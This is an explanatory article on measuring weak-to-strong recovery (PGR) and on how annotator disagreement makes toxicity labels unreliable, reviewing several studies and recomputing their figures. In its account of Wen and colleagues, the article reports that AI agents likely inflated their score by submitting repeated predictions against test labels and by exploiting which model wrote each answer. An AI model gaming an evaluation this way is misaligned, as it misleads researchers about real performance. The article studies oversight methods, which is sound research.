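# Annotator disagreement and unreliable toxicity labels in the measurement of weak-to-strong recovery

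## What weak-to-strong recovery measures and how toxicity labels are made

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a large language model trained on a smaller model's predictions outperforms the smaller model. Researchers study it as a stand-in for people having to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, a problem that grows as AI advances. People's judgments contain mistakes that such a system might be able to avoid repeating. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used a small model in place of the fallible human and a large one in place of the superhuman system, and measured how well the large model performed.

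Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a single number that can come out low on safety tasks such as spotting toxic comments. A low PGR may reflect unreliable labels rather than poor supervision, because the "ground truth" behind a toxicity score usually comes from people who disagreed with each other.

### Three training runs and one ratio

An experiment needs a dataset of labeled texts, such as comments marked "toxic" or "not toxic". Burns and colleagues split the training texts in half. They take a small model already trained on general text and finetune it (train it further) on one half, using the dataset's labels. This model, the weak supervisor, then predicts labels for the other half. They keep its probabilities, so a weak label may be "0.7 toxic" rather than simply "toxic".

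The strong student is a larger model that trains on those predictions. The strong ceiling is another copy of the same larger model, and it trains on the dataset's own labels. In spite of its name the strong ceiling is always a trained model with mistakes of its own, never a theoretical limit. All three models then get a score on the same test set, and

PGR = (student − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

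Suppose the weak supervisor has an accuracy of 0.70 on the test comments, the student 0.76 and the strong ceiling 0.82. The student has closed 0.06 of the 0.12 gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.06 / 0.12 = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that training on the weak labels worked as well as training on the dataset's own labels. PGR is negative if the student scores below its supervisor and above 1 if it beats the strong ceiling.

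PGR is a ratio, so when the gap is narrow, a small change in accuracy changes it a lot. In the example, one percentage point of student accuracy changes PGR by eight points. If the gap were 0.03, it would change PGR by about 33 points. This makes a PGR very hard to judge without its three component scores. The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the experiment with openly available models, had to exclude four of its 25 datasets because all three models scored above 0.999, which left almost no gap to recover. EleutherAI scored with ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Burns and colleagues used plain accuracy on test sets with equally many examples of each class, so guessing would score 50%.

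Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that a student can outperform the weak labels it learned from because a strong pretrained model already has a good grasp of many tasks, and the labels only have to point to the right one. But with unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels perfectly will reproduce the weak supervisor, mistakes included, and PGR will be zero. The experiments showed some of this imitation. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. The supervisor's errors do more harm when the student can easily learn them from the text.

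Experimenters use the dataset's labels to train the weak supervisor, train the strong ceiling, and score all three models. The student never trains on these labels directly, but it is still scored against them. An experimenter can also use them to choose when the student stops training. Burns and colleagues tried this on their language tasks and gained about 15 points of PGR over training to the end, but noted that it "cheats". In their regular runs, they choose when to stop based on the student's agreement with the weak labels.

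Annotator disagreement matters little for some tasks. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" includes a chess puzzle task, where the label is the best move in the position and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. None of the paper's 22 language datasets was a toxicity dataset. A toxicity label records what a few people thought of a comment, so it is safer to call it a reference label, meaning a label used to compute scores, whether or not it deserves to be called ground truth.

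### From ten votes to one label

Civil Comments, a widely used toxicity dataset, is an example of how toxicity labels are made. Its comments come from a plugin of the same name that ran on about 50 English-language news sites. The plugin shut down in 2017 and left its comments in a public archive. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, then had crowd workers (the dataset's rater pool) rate about 1.8 million of them. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon et al., 2019) reports that raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", where toxic meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that would make someone want to leave the conversation.

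If four of ten raters find the invented comment "Anyone who still believes this mayor needs their head examined" toxic, the Civil Comments dataset gives it a toxicity value of 0.4, the share of positive votes. Ten is the standard number of raters, although *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) notes that some comments went to more than 100. Most experiments need a yes or a no, so someone then applies a threshold. *Toxic Conversation*, a ready-made version of the data hosted on Hugging Face, counts a comment as toxic when the share is at least 0.5, so the mayor comment becomes "not toxic". It gets the same label as a real entry that reads, in full, "The public test." and has a toxicity share of zero. If one more rater had found the mayor comment toxic, it would get the same label as a comment that all ten found very toxic.

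Dataset builders choose different thresholds. If ten raters split five to five, the rule just described labels the comment toxic, but a strict majority rule gives no label. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) lists two common ways to handle a tie, discarding the item or asking one more person. Discarding ties removes the comments on which people disagree most, which makes the task look more clear-cut than it is. The same work describes the Dawid-Skene model, an alternative to majority voting that estimates how each rater tends to err and weights the votes accordingly, though majority voting is often about as good.

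*Personas with Attitudes* (2024) uses 571 posts that six people each rated on a five-point scale, and counts a post as toxic when its mean rating exceeds 2.5. If that scale ran from 1 to 5, as it did for a companion set of posts, its midpoint is 3. A post rated 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3 would then count as toxic even though nobody rated it above the midpoint.

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) tests how much information is lost when annotators' votes are reduced to a majority label. At least ten people judged whether each of about 116,000 Wikipedia discussion comments contained a personal attack. The study then trained the same classifiers twice, once on the majority label and once on the share of votes. If seven out of ten people called a comment an attack, the first version learned from the label "attack" and the second from the value 0.7. The classifiers trained on vote shares were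 much better at ranking comments by how many people would object, as one would expect, but they were also slightly better at predicting the majority label, for all four model designs. The split votes therefore contained information about the text that the majority label left out.

Their comparison also clarifies what a weak label means. When a classifier trained on majority labels outputs 0.7, that is its estimated probability that most raters would say "attack", not the share of raters who would. So when a weak supervisor trains on thresholded labels and passes its probabilities to a student, the student receives the supervisor's uncertainty about the majority verdict. Thresholding has already removed the information about how much the raters disagreed.

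Class balancing adds another distortion. Only about 8% of Civil Comments count as toxic, and Burns and colleagues randomly drop examples from the larger class whenever it exceeds 55%. Applying this rule to Civil Comments would remove around 1.5 million non-toxic comments. Most of these would probably be bland remarks on which all the raters agreed, so borderline comments would make up a larger share of the balanced test set than of the original data.

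Users of a dataset can inspect only the labeling information its builders published. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, found that most datasets include only the final label. Some add the share of votes, which reveals close calls. Fewer give every individual vote under an anonymous rater number, which lets users see whether the same raters repeatedly take the same side, and only some recent datasets describe the raters. A dataset may also have a fuller release, so it is worth checking for one. The copy of Civil Comments described in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"* has one toxicity number per comment and no votes, but VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reported that Jigsaw later published the individual judgments of almost 9,000 raters.

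### Agreement above chance

Individual votes can be used to measure how far the raters agreed, but the raw percentage of agreement is a poor guide when one class is rare. The computational linguist Artstein gives an example from gene names, in which a text has over 19,000 words and symbols and about 200 belong to the phenomenon being annotated. If two annotators each mark 200 words or symbols with no overlap, they still agree on 98% of the text.

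Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* the formula reads

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the share of items on which two raters agree and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is therefore the part of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two gene annotators come out a hair below zero.

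Correcting for chance agreement has a large effect on toxicity labels when toxic comments are rare. Suppose two raters each mark 8 of 100 comments as toxic, with 4 in common. They agree on 92 comments, so Po is 0.92. By chance, both would say "toxic" on 0.08 × 0.08 of the comments and "not toxic" on 0.92 × 0.92, so Pe is about 0.85 and kappa is about 0.46. If half the comments were toxic and the raters still agreed on 92 in 100, kappa would be 0.84. A kappa from the original dataset therefore does not carry over to a balanced test set, even if raw agreement is the same.

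Cohen's kappa handles two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and ordered answers. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same votes had fallen on the comments at random. Wulczyn and colleagues chose it because their raters each saw a different, partly overlapping set of comments, and they got an alpha of 0.45. For ordered answers, alpha can treat a disagreement between "Very Toxic" and "Toxic" as smaller than one between "Very Toxic" and "Not Toxic". That seems right for toxicity, but Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, warn that such weighting makes the result even harder to interpret.

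Kappa and alpha don't show why annotators disagree. An alpha of 0.45 could come from careless annotators or from careful ones with different convictions, and these are very different situations for a recovery score.

### Why the votes differ

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) collects the causes that researchers have found for disagreement about toxicity. For judging a PGR, these causes can be grouped into accidental errors, ambiguous instructions and stable differences of opinion.

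Slips are mistakes that a rater would take back if asked, such as a misclick, a lapse of attention, or a nasty sentence missed while hurrying through a long comment. Collecting more votes quickly reduces the label errors that slips cause, provided the slips are independent. If each rater errs on a clear-cut comment one time in ten, a rule that needs five votes of ten gives the wrong label about once in 600 comments. But raters' mistakes aren't always independent. Zhang and colleagues describe raters who save time by looking for swear words, and ten people who use this shortcut will make the same mistake. The result is a patterned label error, a wrong label that can be predicted from the text, and a model can learn it. A misclick causes a random label error, which can't be predicted from the text.

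Some disagreement comes from ambiguous instructions, which are the requester's fault. If the guidelines don't say whether a comment is toxic when it quotes an insult in order to condemn it, or when it answers abuse with abuse, careful raters will decide differently. Better instructions can remove this kind of disagreement. Wulczyn and colleagues tried several wordings of their question on 1,000 comments and kept the one with the highest agreement. Their final form has a separate option for attacks that a comment only reports or quotes. High agreement on a wording doesn't prove that it is the right question to ask.

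Some raters also disagree after reading a comment carefully and understanding the instructions, and would give the same answers a week later. A comment that divides raters for this reason is a contested item. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite earlier work in which feminist and anti-racist activists differed systematically from crowd workers over what counts as hate speech. In their own analysis, the majority label for disgust agreed only weakly with 27 of the 82 raters.

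Adding raters does not remove disagreement about whether a comment is toxic. Suppose 45% of the rater pool finds a comment toxic. Ten raters drawn at random will reach the 0.5 threshold about half the time, and a hundred will reach it nearly one time in five. Even if the builders polled the whole pool and labeled the comment "not toxic", 45% of the pool would still disagree with the label, and they wouldn't be mistaken. No predictor, however capable, can reach a perfect score on labels like these. The highest score any predictor could reach is the noise ceiling, which is separate from the strong ceiling.

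Zhang and colleagues admit that these causes are difficult to tell apart in real data, and quality control can make this harder. Wulczyn and colleagues removed workers who got fewer than 70% of a set of test questions right. This filters out careless raters, but it could also remove a rater with a sincere but unusual idea of what an attack is.

Unreliable labels may also have lowered measured recovery in the original experiments. Burns and colleagues recovered roughly a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answer people preferred, against about half on the language benchmarks, and the preference labels are also human votes. Poor labels can't be the whole explanation, because recovery rose when the models got extra training on the preference texts without labels, while the reference labels stayed the same. It is unclear from the experiment whether the labels also lowered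 the score. Anyone who gets a low PGR on a toxicity dataset likewise has to find out whether the student is learning less from its weak supervisor or the reference labels are unreliable.

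## What published safety experiments used as ground truth

A low PGR on a safety task needs a special explanation only if other tasks score higher. The impression that they do comes from Burns and colleagues, who found low recovery in reward modeling, the task of predicting which chatbot answer people prefer. With plain finetuning on weak labels, PGR almost never exceeded 20% on that task, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. On the language tasks, PGR stayed above 20% even when a very small model supervised a very large one, and it often exceeded 50% with the largest students.

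### Preferences, language tasks and chess

Some of the 22 language tasks have labels that record people's judgments, so the results don't show that students recover facts well and opinions badly. Four tasks come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments in which a model has to decide, for example, whether an excuse is valid. Others ask whether a tweet is positive, or whether an answer about a social situation is right. Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names in their plots with numbers, for confidentiality, so readers can't tell whether students recovered less on the moral tasks than on the science questions.

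The language-task models also trained for up to two passes through the data with early stopping, while the reward models trained for one pass without it. The extra training on unlabeled preference texts raised reward-modeling PGR by 10 to 20 points, and adding the "cheating" early stop brought it to 30–40%, about the level of the other tasks. Burns and colleagues list the original difference in PGR among their open questions.

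Burns and colleagues describe each preference label as one labeler's choice between two answers. With only one vote per pair, even someone with access to the data couldn't tell a mistake from a sincere minority preference. Outsiders can't inspect the labels at all, because the data are proprietary.

PGR can be low even when the labels are not a matter of opinion, as with the chess puzzles. There it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and exceeded 40% only when supervisor and student were closer in size.

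Wen, Qiu and colleagues offer a better comparison in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* because they used the same two models on every task, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. One task was to pick the better of two chat answers, with training labels from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of human ratings. The other two were to judge whether a math solution or a piece of code was correct. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat task and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Most baselines across the three tasks scored around 0.2, so human preferences were about as hard to recover as checkable answers. However, the researchers had deliberately removed easy patterns from the data, which probably lowered the scores on all three tasks.

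They then had nine AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, work on the chat task. After five days, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97. The agents could submit unlimited predictions and see the PGR for each, so part of that score may come from selecting methods that happened to fit the test labels. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Even so, the agents could not have reached 0.97 if human preference labels alone kept PGR near 0.2.

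### A pilot study of safety and toxicity

Preference between chat answers is related to toxicity but distinct from it. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (2025), by Ye, Xiao and Hui, applies the method directly to safety and toxicity. Its experiments use OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 models, released in 2018 and 2019.

The safety task is to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. Ye and colleagues got the safe prompts by asking ChatGPT to write 100 "safe and useful" ones. These cover topics such as the cultural significance of music festivals, the importance of the World Bank and how a hydrogen fuel cell works. A prompt is therefore labeled safe because of where it came from, and no group of people voted on the label.

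This way of labeling uses no human raters, so it can't show where people would disagree. One sample prompt, which the strong ceiling refuses to answer, asks how to build a website that automatically plays adult videos. Many people would call that a nuisance but not unsafe. The models may also learn the wrong distinction. ChatGPT's safe prompts read like essay titles, so a classifier could do well by recognizing that style. In a similar case, Wen and colleagues' agents worked out which model had written each piece of code and which models were more often right, and used that to predict the labels.

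On the safety task, the student's PGR was 0.181. After voting, a step meant to improve the weak labels, the supervisor and the student both scored higher, but PGR fell to 0.174. This can happen because the supervisor's score is in both the numerator and the denominator of PGR. A PGR of 0.181 means the student's score is about 18% of the way from the supervisor's score to the ceiling's. If the supervisor's score rises and the ceiling's stays the same, the student's score must rise by about 82% as much to keep PGR the same. If it rises by less, PGR falls even though the student has improved.

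Suppose, with invented scores, that the supervisor starts at 0.70, the student at 0.736 and the ceiling at 0.90. PGR is 0.036 / 0.20 = 0.18. If voting raises the supervisor to 0.74 and the student to 0.768, PGR falls to 0.028 / 0.16 = 0.175, even though the student's distance from the ceiling shrinks from 0.164 to 0.132. The student with the lower PGR is the better safety classifier. So a drop in PGR from 0.181 to 0.174 is not evidence that voting did harm.

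For toxicity, the models continue a given piece of text and Perspective API scores the continuation. Perspective is a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Civil Comments, and gives a text a number between 0 and 1. A lower score is better here. The weak supervisor scored 0.259, the student 0.222 and the strong ceiling 0.200, and the published PGR is 0.373. Putting the three scores into the paper's own formula gives

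(0.222 − 0.259) / (0.200 − 0.259) = (−0.037) / (−0.059) = 0.627

The formula also works for a score that should go down, because the numerator and denominator are both negative. The published figure comes from (0.222 − 0.200) / (0.259 − 0.200), which gives the share of the gap that the student did *not* recover. The student recovered nearly two thirds of the gap, more than Burns and colleagues typically recovered on the language tasks, so the published figure is not evidence of low recovery on toxicity. The latest version of the paper may have corrected the number, so it is worth checking before quoting the result.

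The 0.627 figure also has problems. Human raters affect it only indirectly, because Perspective was trained on their votes and then scored the models' output. Some of the text it scored was strange. In one example, the prompt is a sentence about virtual reality sickness. The weak supervisor's whole continuation, ", they feel ridiculous the x", scored 0.505. The student's rambling continuation about being "a black knight in the face of the world" scored 0.455. The strong ceiling's continuation, which consisted of fairly normal sentences about a headset manufacturer, scored 0.014.

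These seem unlikely to offend anyone. Perspective was trained on comments that people wrote, so its toxicity scores for incoherent text don't mean much. If many continuations were like this, part of the fall from 0.259 to 0.200 reflects better English, and PGR partly measures how much fluency the student recovered. Having people read a few dozen continuations would be enough to find out.

### Harmlessness preferences

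A harmlessness dataset usually pairs each prompt with two answers and a label marking the less harmful one. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used one of these datasets, CAI-Harmless. They drew three random subsets of 4,000 items, one to finetune the models on reference labels, one for the weak supervisor to label and one for testing. The models came from the GPT-2 family and Pythia, a series of small open models. A model gets an item right if it gives the answer labelled less harmful the higher score.

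Yao and colleagues call the two answers in each item "human-preferred" and "human-rejected". However, the paper they cite for the dataset, "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", describes an Anthropic method in which a model uses a written list of principles to judge which answer is less harmful. The labels in CAI-Harmless therefore probably record a model's judgment rather than a person's, and it would be a mistake to look for annotator disagreement in them before checking the dataset's documentation. A model's labels can still be wrong, but their errors are likely to be more consistent than a crowd's and so easier for a student to learn.

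The results appear as accuracy curves rather than PGRs. Students did better when their supervisors were larger. More useful for judging a low score is the theorem that the experiments illustrate. Let E be a model's error, meaning how far its predicted probabilities lie from the ground truth, and let D be the distance between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. Both use Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Then, for some constant C,

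E(weak) − C√D ≤ E(student) ≤ E(weak) + C√D

A student that copies its supervisor closely has a small D, so its error must be close to the supervisor's. Training on weak labels aims to make D small. The inequality holds for any set of labels used as ground truth, so close copying leads to a low PGR whether the reference labels are good or bad. Close copying is the main alternative to bad labels as an explanation for a low PGR. Experimenters can check for it by computing D, which requires no reference labels.

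*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) does report PGR for a harmlessness experiment. The experiment used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic collection of pairs of chatbot answers in which people marked the better one. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model supplied weak preferences, and a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family learned to write answers from them. GPT-4o judged answers to 1,000 harmlessness prompts, and each model was scored by its win rate. The supervisor won 59.82% of the time, the student 61.49% and the strong ceiling 66.98%, for a PGR of 0.23.

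Crowd workers' choices in HH-RLHF trained the supervisor and the ceiling, but GPT-4o's verdicts produced the scores, so the PGR of 0.23 doesn't directly measure agreement with the crowd workers. If GPT-4o and the crowd workers judged harm differently, a student could move toward one and away from the other.

The PGR is also very imprecise. For a win rate near 61% on 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the student's entire 1.67-point gain over its supervisor. Because the strong ceiling was only about seven points above the supervisor, a 1.5-point error in the student's win rate alone would move PGR by 0.21.

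Jeon and colleagues raised the PGR to 0.53 with a method called RAVEN, which trains several weak supervisors, starts the student on examples where they all agree, and then has the student learn how much weight to give each supervisor. Using three supervisors with equal weights didn't help (0.22). In a second version, the supervisors trained on helpfulness preferences instead of harmlessness, and the PGRs were similar, at 0.22 for plain training and 0.59 for RAVEN. The published table lists the same win rate for the weak supervisor in both versions, 59.82%, though it should have trained on different data. The ceiling's win rates are also identical, even though the version with helpfulness supervisors had three times as much finetuning data. The same pair of scores seems to have been used for both versions, in which case at least one set of PGRs was calculated from the wrong endpoints.

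The better method changed the PGR a great deal, even with preferences from the same people and the same judge. As with reward modeling, a low PGR from plain finetuning may be well below what a better method could reach with the same labels.

### Tasks with an answer key

Recent work on tasks with checkable answers reports much higher recovery, which makes recovery on safety tasks look worse by comparison. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the weak model's internal activations whether each of its answers is correct. They then trained the student only on the answers that scored highest. On multiple-choice questions, the student's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of training on the official answers in five of eight pairings of weak model and student, and better in one.

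Their headline measure is called "Recovery", and it is not PGR. It starts from the untrained student's score instead of the weak supervisor's:

Recovery = (student − untrained student) / (strong ceiling − untrained student)

This can make a large difference in either direction. In one multiple-choice pairing, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that scored 43.1% supervised a 13-billion-parameter one. The larger model scored 73.8% before any training, 74.7% after plain training on weak labels and 81.2% after training on the official answers. Recovery is 12%, but PGR is 31.6 / 38.1 = 83%. The untrained student would already have had a PGR of 81% because it was more accurate than its supervisor.

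On chess puzzles, by contrast, PGR is lower than Recovery. With the same two models, the supervisor solved 28.5% of the puzzles, the untrained student none, the student after plain training 38.3% and the ceiling 54.5%. That gives a Recovery of 70% but a PGR of only 38%. Filtering the weak labels by trust raised Recovery to 76% and PGR to 50%. The high Recovery figures from *Trust Functions* therefore need to be converted to PGR before they are compared with PGR from a safety task. Conversion makes the multiple-choice results look even better and the result for this chess pairing look ordinary.

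The method depends on a dataset in which each answer is simply right or wrong, and contested items in Civil Comments have no such answer. For the invented comment about the mayor, which four of ten raters found toxic, a trust function would learn to distrust the weak supervisor whenever its label matched the view of those four. The function would become good at predicting the majority's view, which raises the score but may or may not be what a safety team wants.

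Answer keys also contain mistakes, but someone can find them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate moves that their filter kept although the dataset marked them as wrong. Many were stronger than the official answer. Restoring the official answers changed fewer than 5% of the training labels and lowered the largest student's accuracy from 44.1% to 43.6%. No comparable engine exists for toxicity, so a toxicity label can only be checked against another person's opinion.

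Plain finetuning can also do badly on tasks with indisputable answers. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to supervise the 70-billion-parameter version. Plain finetuning gave a PGR of 0.07 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 0.36 on MATH, a harder set. With a pair of DeepSeek models, PGR was 0.51 on GSM8K and 0.66 on MATH. To improve on this, they first kept only the questions on which the weak model gave mostly the same answer in ten attempts. The partly trained student then answered the discarded questions, and they added its most consistent answers to the training set. PGR rose to between 0.90 and 1.27.

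The PGR of 0.07 also comes from a narrow gap between supervisor and ceiling. The published accuracies and PGRs imply that the ceiling was 5.6 points above the supervisor and the student 0.4 points above the supervisor. On the 1,319 test problems, the standard error of an accuracy near 75% is 1.2 points, or 0.21 in PGR. The MATH figures also contain an error. The text gives the plainly trained Llama student's accuracy as 18.2%, which is roughly the supervisor's score, but the reported PGRs only fit an accuracy of about 23%. Recomputing a PGR from its three scores takes a minute and reveals an error in two of these papers.

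### Where the reference labels came from

With plain finetuning, the safety experiments above recovered between a tenth and a quarter of the gap, except the toxicity experiment, which recovered much more. That is less than on most of the language and multiple-choice tasks, but results on math, code and chess have been equally low. There may be a deficit on safety labels, but a PGR of 0.2 alone doesn't establish one. The table lists what each experiment scored against. A dash means the number has to come from the dataset's documentation or the experimenters' code. "Plain" means ordinary finetuning on weak labels.

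| Experiment | Source of reference labels | Raters per item | PGR | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, 22 language tasks | Published dataset labels, some of them human judgments | Varies | Above 0.2, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Varies |
| Burns and colleagues, reward modeling | People's choices between two chatbot answers | One, as described | About 0.1 plain; 0.3–0.4 with extra training and "cheating" early stopping | – |
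| Burns and colleagues, chess | Puzzle solutions | None needed | About 0 to above 0.4 | 5,000 |
| Wen and colleagues, chat preference | Human ratings for training; two further benchmarks for part of the test | – | 0.23 tuned by people; 0.97 by AI agents | – |
| Ye and colleagues, safety | Origin of the prompt; ChatGPT wrote safe ones | None | 0.181; 0.174 with voting | – |
| Ye and colleagues, toxicity | Perspective API scores | None directly | 0.627 recalculated; 0.373 as published | – |
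| Yao and colleagues, harmlessness | CAI-Harmless, probably a model's judgments | Probably none | Accuracy curves instead of PGR | 4,000 |
| Jeon and colleagues, harmlessness | People's choices for training; GPT-4o for scoring | One model as judge | 0.23 plain; 0.53 with RAVEN | 1,000 |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, multiple choice (OLMo 2, 1B to 13B) | Answer keys | None needed | 0.83 plain; 0.99 filtered (both recalculated) | – |
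| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, chess (OLMo 2, 1B to 13B) | Puzzle solutions | None needed | 0.38 plain; 0.50 filtered (both recalculated) | – |
| Shi and colleagues, math | Answer keys | None needed | 0.07–0.66 plain; 0.90–1.27 after two stages | 1,319 and 500 |

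## Estimating how much the raters disagree

Published agreement figures can't replace measuring agreement on the dataset being used. Builders compute them on different samples, with different numbers of raters, and sometimes on votes that weren't used as labels. *Toxic language detection* (Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni, 2023) reviews 54 Arabic datasets. In five of them, one person labeled every text, and two or three others labeled only a sample to measure agreement. A kappa of 0.8 on that sample would show that a second person usually agrees with the first. But a model trained on the dataset would still learn from one person's votes, including many slips that a majority vote among three people would have corrected.

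### Votes and instructions

To measure agreement, a user needs the individual votes, an anonymous ID for each rater and the raters' instructions. It also helps to know how the builders cleaned the votes, because cleaning usually raises agreement. Wulczyn and colleagues deleted votes where the same worker had called a comment both an attack and not an attack. Those contradictions were direct evidence of how often workers disagreed with themselves, and the alpha of 0.45 describes only the remaining votes.

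The instructions matter because raters for two toxicity datasets may have answered different questions. Civil Comments raters judged whether a comment was rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave the conversation. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, asked annotators whether a Reddit comment might come across as toxic, polarizing or otherwise negative toward someone. That is a much lower bar, and between a third and just over half of the comments met it by majority vote, depending on the language. The share was this high partly because a language model had already selected conversations likely to contain toxicity.

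Better instructions don't always produce more agreement. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, had 56 people judge 20 German tweets about refugees. Twenty-five of them saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 used their own idea of hate speech. The definition did not consistently raise agreement, but people who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for the others.

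### Agreement on the toxic class

When toxic comments are rare, raters can agree on nearly everything and still disagree about most of the comments that matter. It is therefore worth computing agreement for the toxic class alone. Take every "toxic" vote in the dataset and ask what share of the other raters of the same comment also voted "toxic". The average over all these votes is

toxic-class agreement = Σ t(t − 1)/(n − 1) ÷ Σ t

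where n is the number of raters a comment had, t is how many of them voted "toxic", and the sums run over all comments with at least two raters. For the two raters in the earlier example, who each marked 8 of 100 comments as toxic with 4 in common, raw agreement was 92% but toxic-class agreement is only 50%.

*Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) relabeled 100 random comments from Civil Comments, 9 of which were originally labeled toxic. Five researchers voted on each comment, judging by their own values rather than by a list of offensive words. Their majority label matched the original on 92 comments. The published counts imply that the majority confirmed only 4 of the 9 toxic labels and labeled 2 other comments toxic.

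Class balancing makes this worse. In a test set where half the comments come from the toxic class, the same rates of disagreement would lower agreement between the two sets of labels from 92% to about 71%. This estimate is imprecise because it relies on only nine toxic comments, but a user can repeat the calculation on a larger sample in an afternoon.

The datasets in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023), a competition on learning from disagreement, include each rater's votes. One contains 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit, each rated by the same six people. All six agreed on 69% of the tweets, but at most 18% were positive on any one question, so tweets with at least one dissenting vote outnumber the positives. When the vote was tied three to three, the organizers chose the reference label at random.

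The share of unanimous items also depends on how many people rated each item. On 100 posts from HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, Arhin and colleagues found that two annotators agreed on 81%, but after three more labeled the posts, all five agreed on only 56%. A dataset with three raters per item will have a larger share of unanimous items than one with ten, even if any two raters are equally likely to disagree in both, so these shares are only comparable between datasets with the same number of raters per item.

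### Published figures, dataset by dataset

The table lists how much raters agreed on toxicity, hate speech or personal attacks. A dash marks a detail to look up in the dataset's documentation. Ross and colleagues take the usual standard from Klaus Krippendorff: alpha should reach 0.80, or about 0.66 where some uncertainty is tolerable. Only one of the datasets comes close to 0.80.

| Texts | Raters per text | Answers | Agreement | Source |
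|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, personal attacks | 10 or more | Attack or not | Alpha 0.45 | Wulczyn and colleagues |
| Wikipedia comments, toxicity | 10 | Five points | Alpha 0.49 among men, 0.47 among women | Binns and colleagues |
| 541 German tweets, researchers | 2 | Yes or no | Alpha 0.38 | Ross and colleagues |
| 20 German tweets, other people | 25 or 31 | Yes or no; six points for offensiveness | Alpha 0.18–0.29 | Ross and colleagues |
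| English tweets, toxicity | – | Four points | Fleiss' kappa 0.25 | Second-hand, in Dutta and colleagues |
| Civil Comments, original votes | Varies | Two or four points | Alpha 0.14 | Dutta and colleagues |
| Civil Comments, three new rater pools | 5 from each pool | Four points | Alpha 0.20–0.27 | Dutta and colleagues |
| 50 Civil Comments, two expert pools | 6 and 4 | Four points | Alpha 0.27 and 0.40 | Dutta and colleagues |
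| Reddit comments in six languages | 3 | Yes or no | Fleiss' kappa 0.32–0.60 | Schouten and colleagues |
| #MeToo tweets, hate speech | – | – | Alpha 0.78 | *#MeTooMA* |

The alpha of "about 0.5" for Wikipedia toxicity is a rounded figure for the male raters in *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017), which computed alpha separately for men and women. The raters were crowd workers who scored comments on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy contribution". The 0.45 from Wulczyn and colleagues measures agreement about personal attacks instead. About a third of their comments were a random sample, of which 0.9% were attacks. The rest came from users whom Wikipedia had blocked, and 16.9% of those were attacks. Chance-corrected agreement depends on how common the toxic class is, so neither figure necessarily holds for another sample of Wikipedia comments.

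The figure of 0.38 comes from the six researchers who ran the German study. Two of them rated each tweet, and all six knew the published definitions of hate speech. They had collected the tweets by searching for hashtags that people use to insult refugees, so few were clearly not hate speech.

Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, quote the kappa of 0.25 for tweets, credit it to *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), and describe 20,000 English tweets on which agreement was low even among raters who had experienced online harassment. The study that collected the votes would be a better source for the figure.

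Their own measurements cover 25,500 Civil Comments, many of which mention Black or LGBTQ people. The original votes give an alpha of only 0.136. Jigsaw researchers later had five people from each of three new rater pools judge every comment, and agreement within each pool was somewhat higher. The original scale is described as both a yes-or-no vote and a four-point scale, so part of the difference in agreement may come from the scale.

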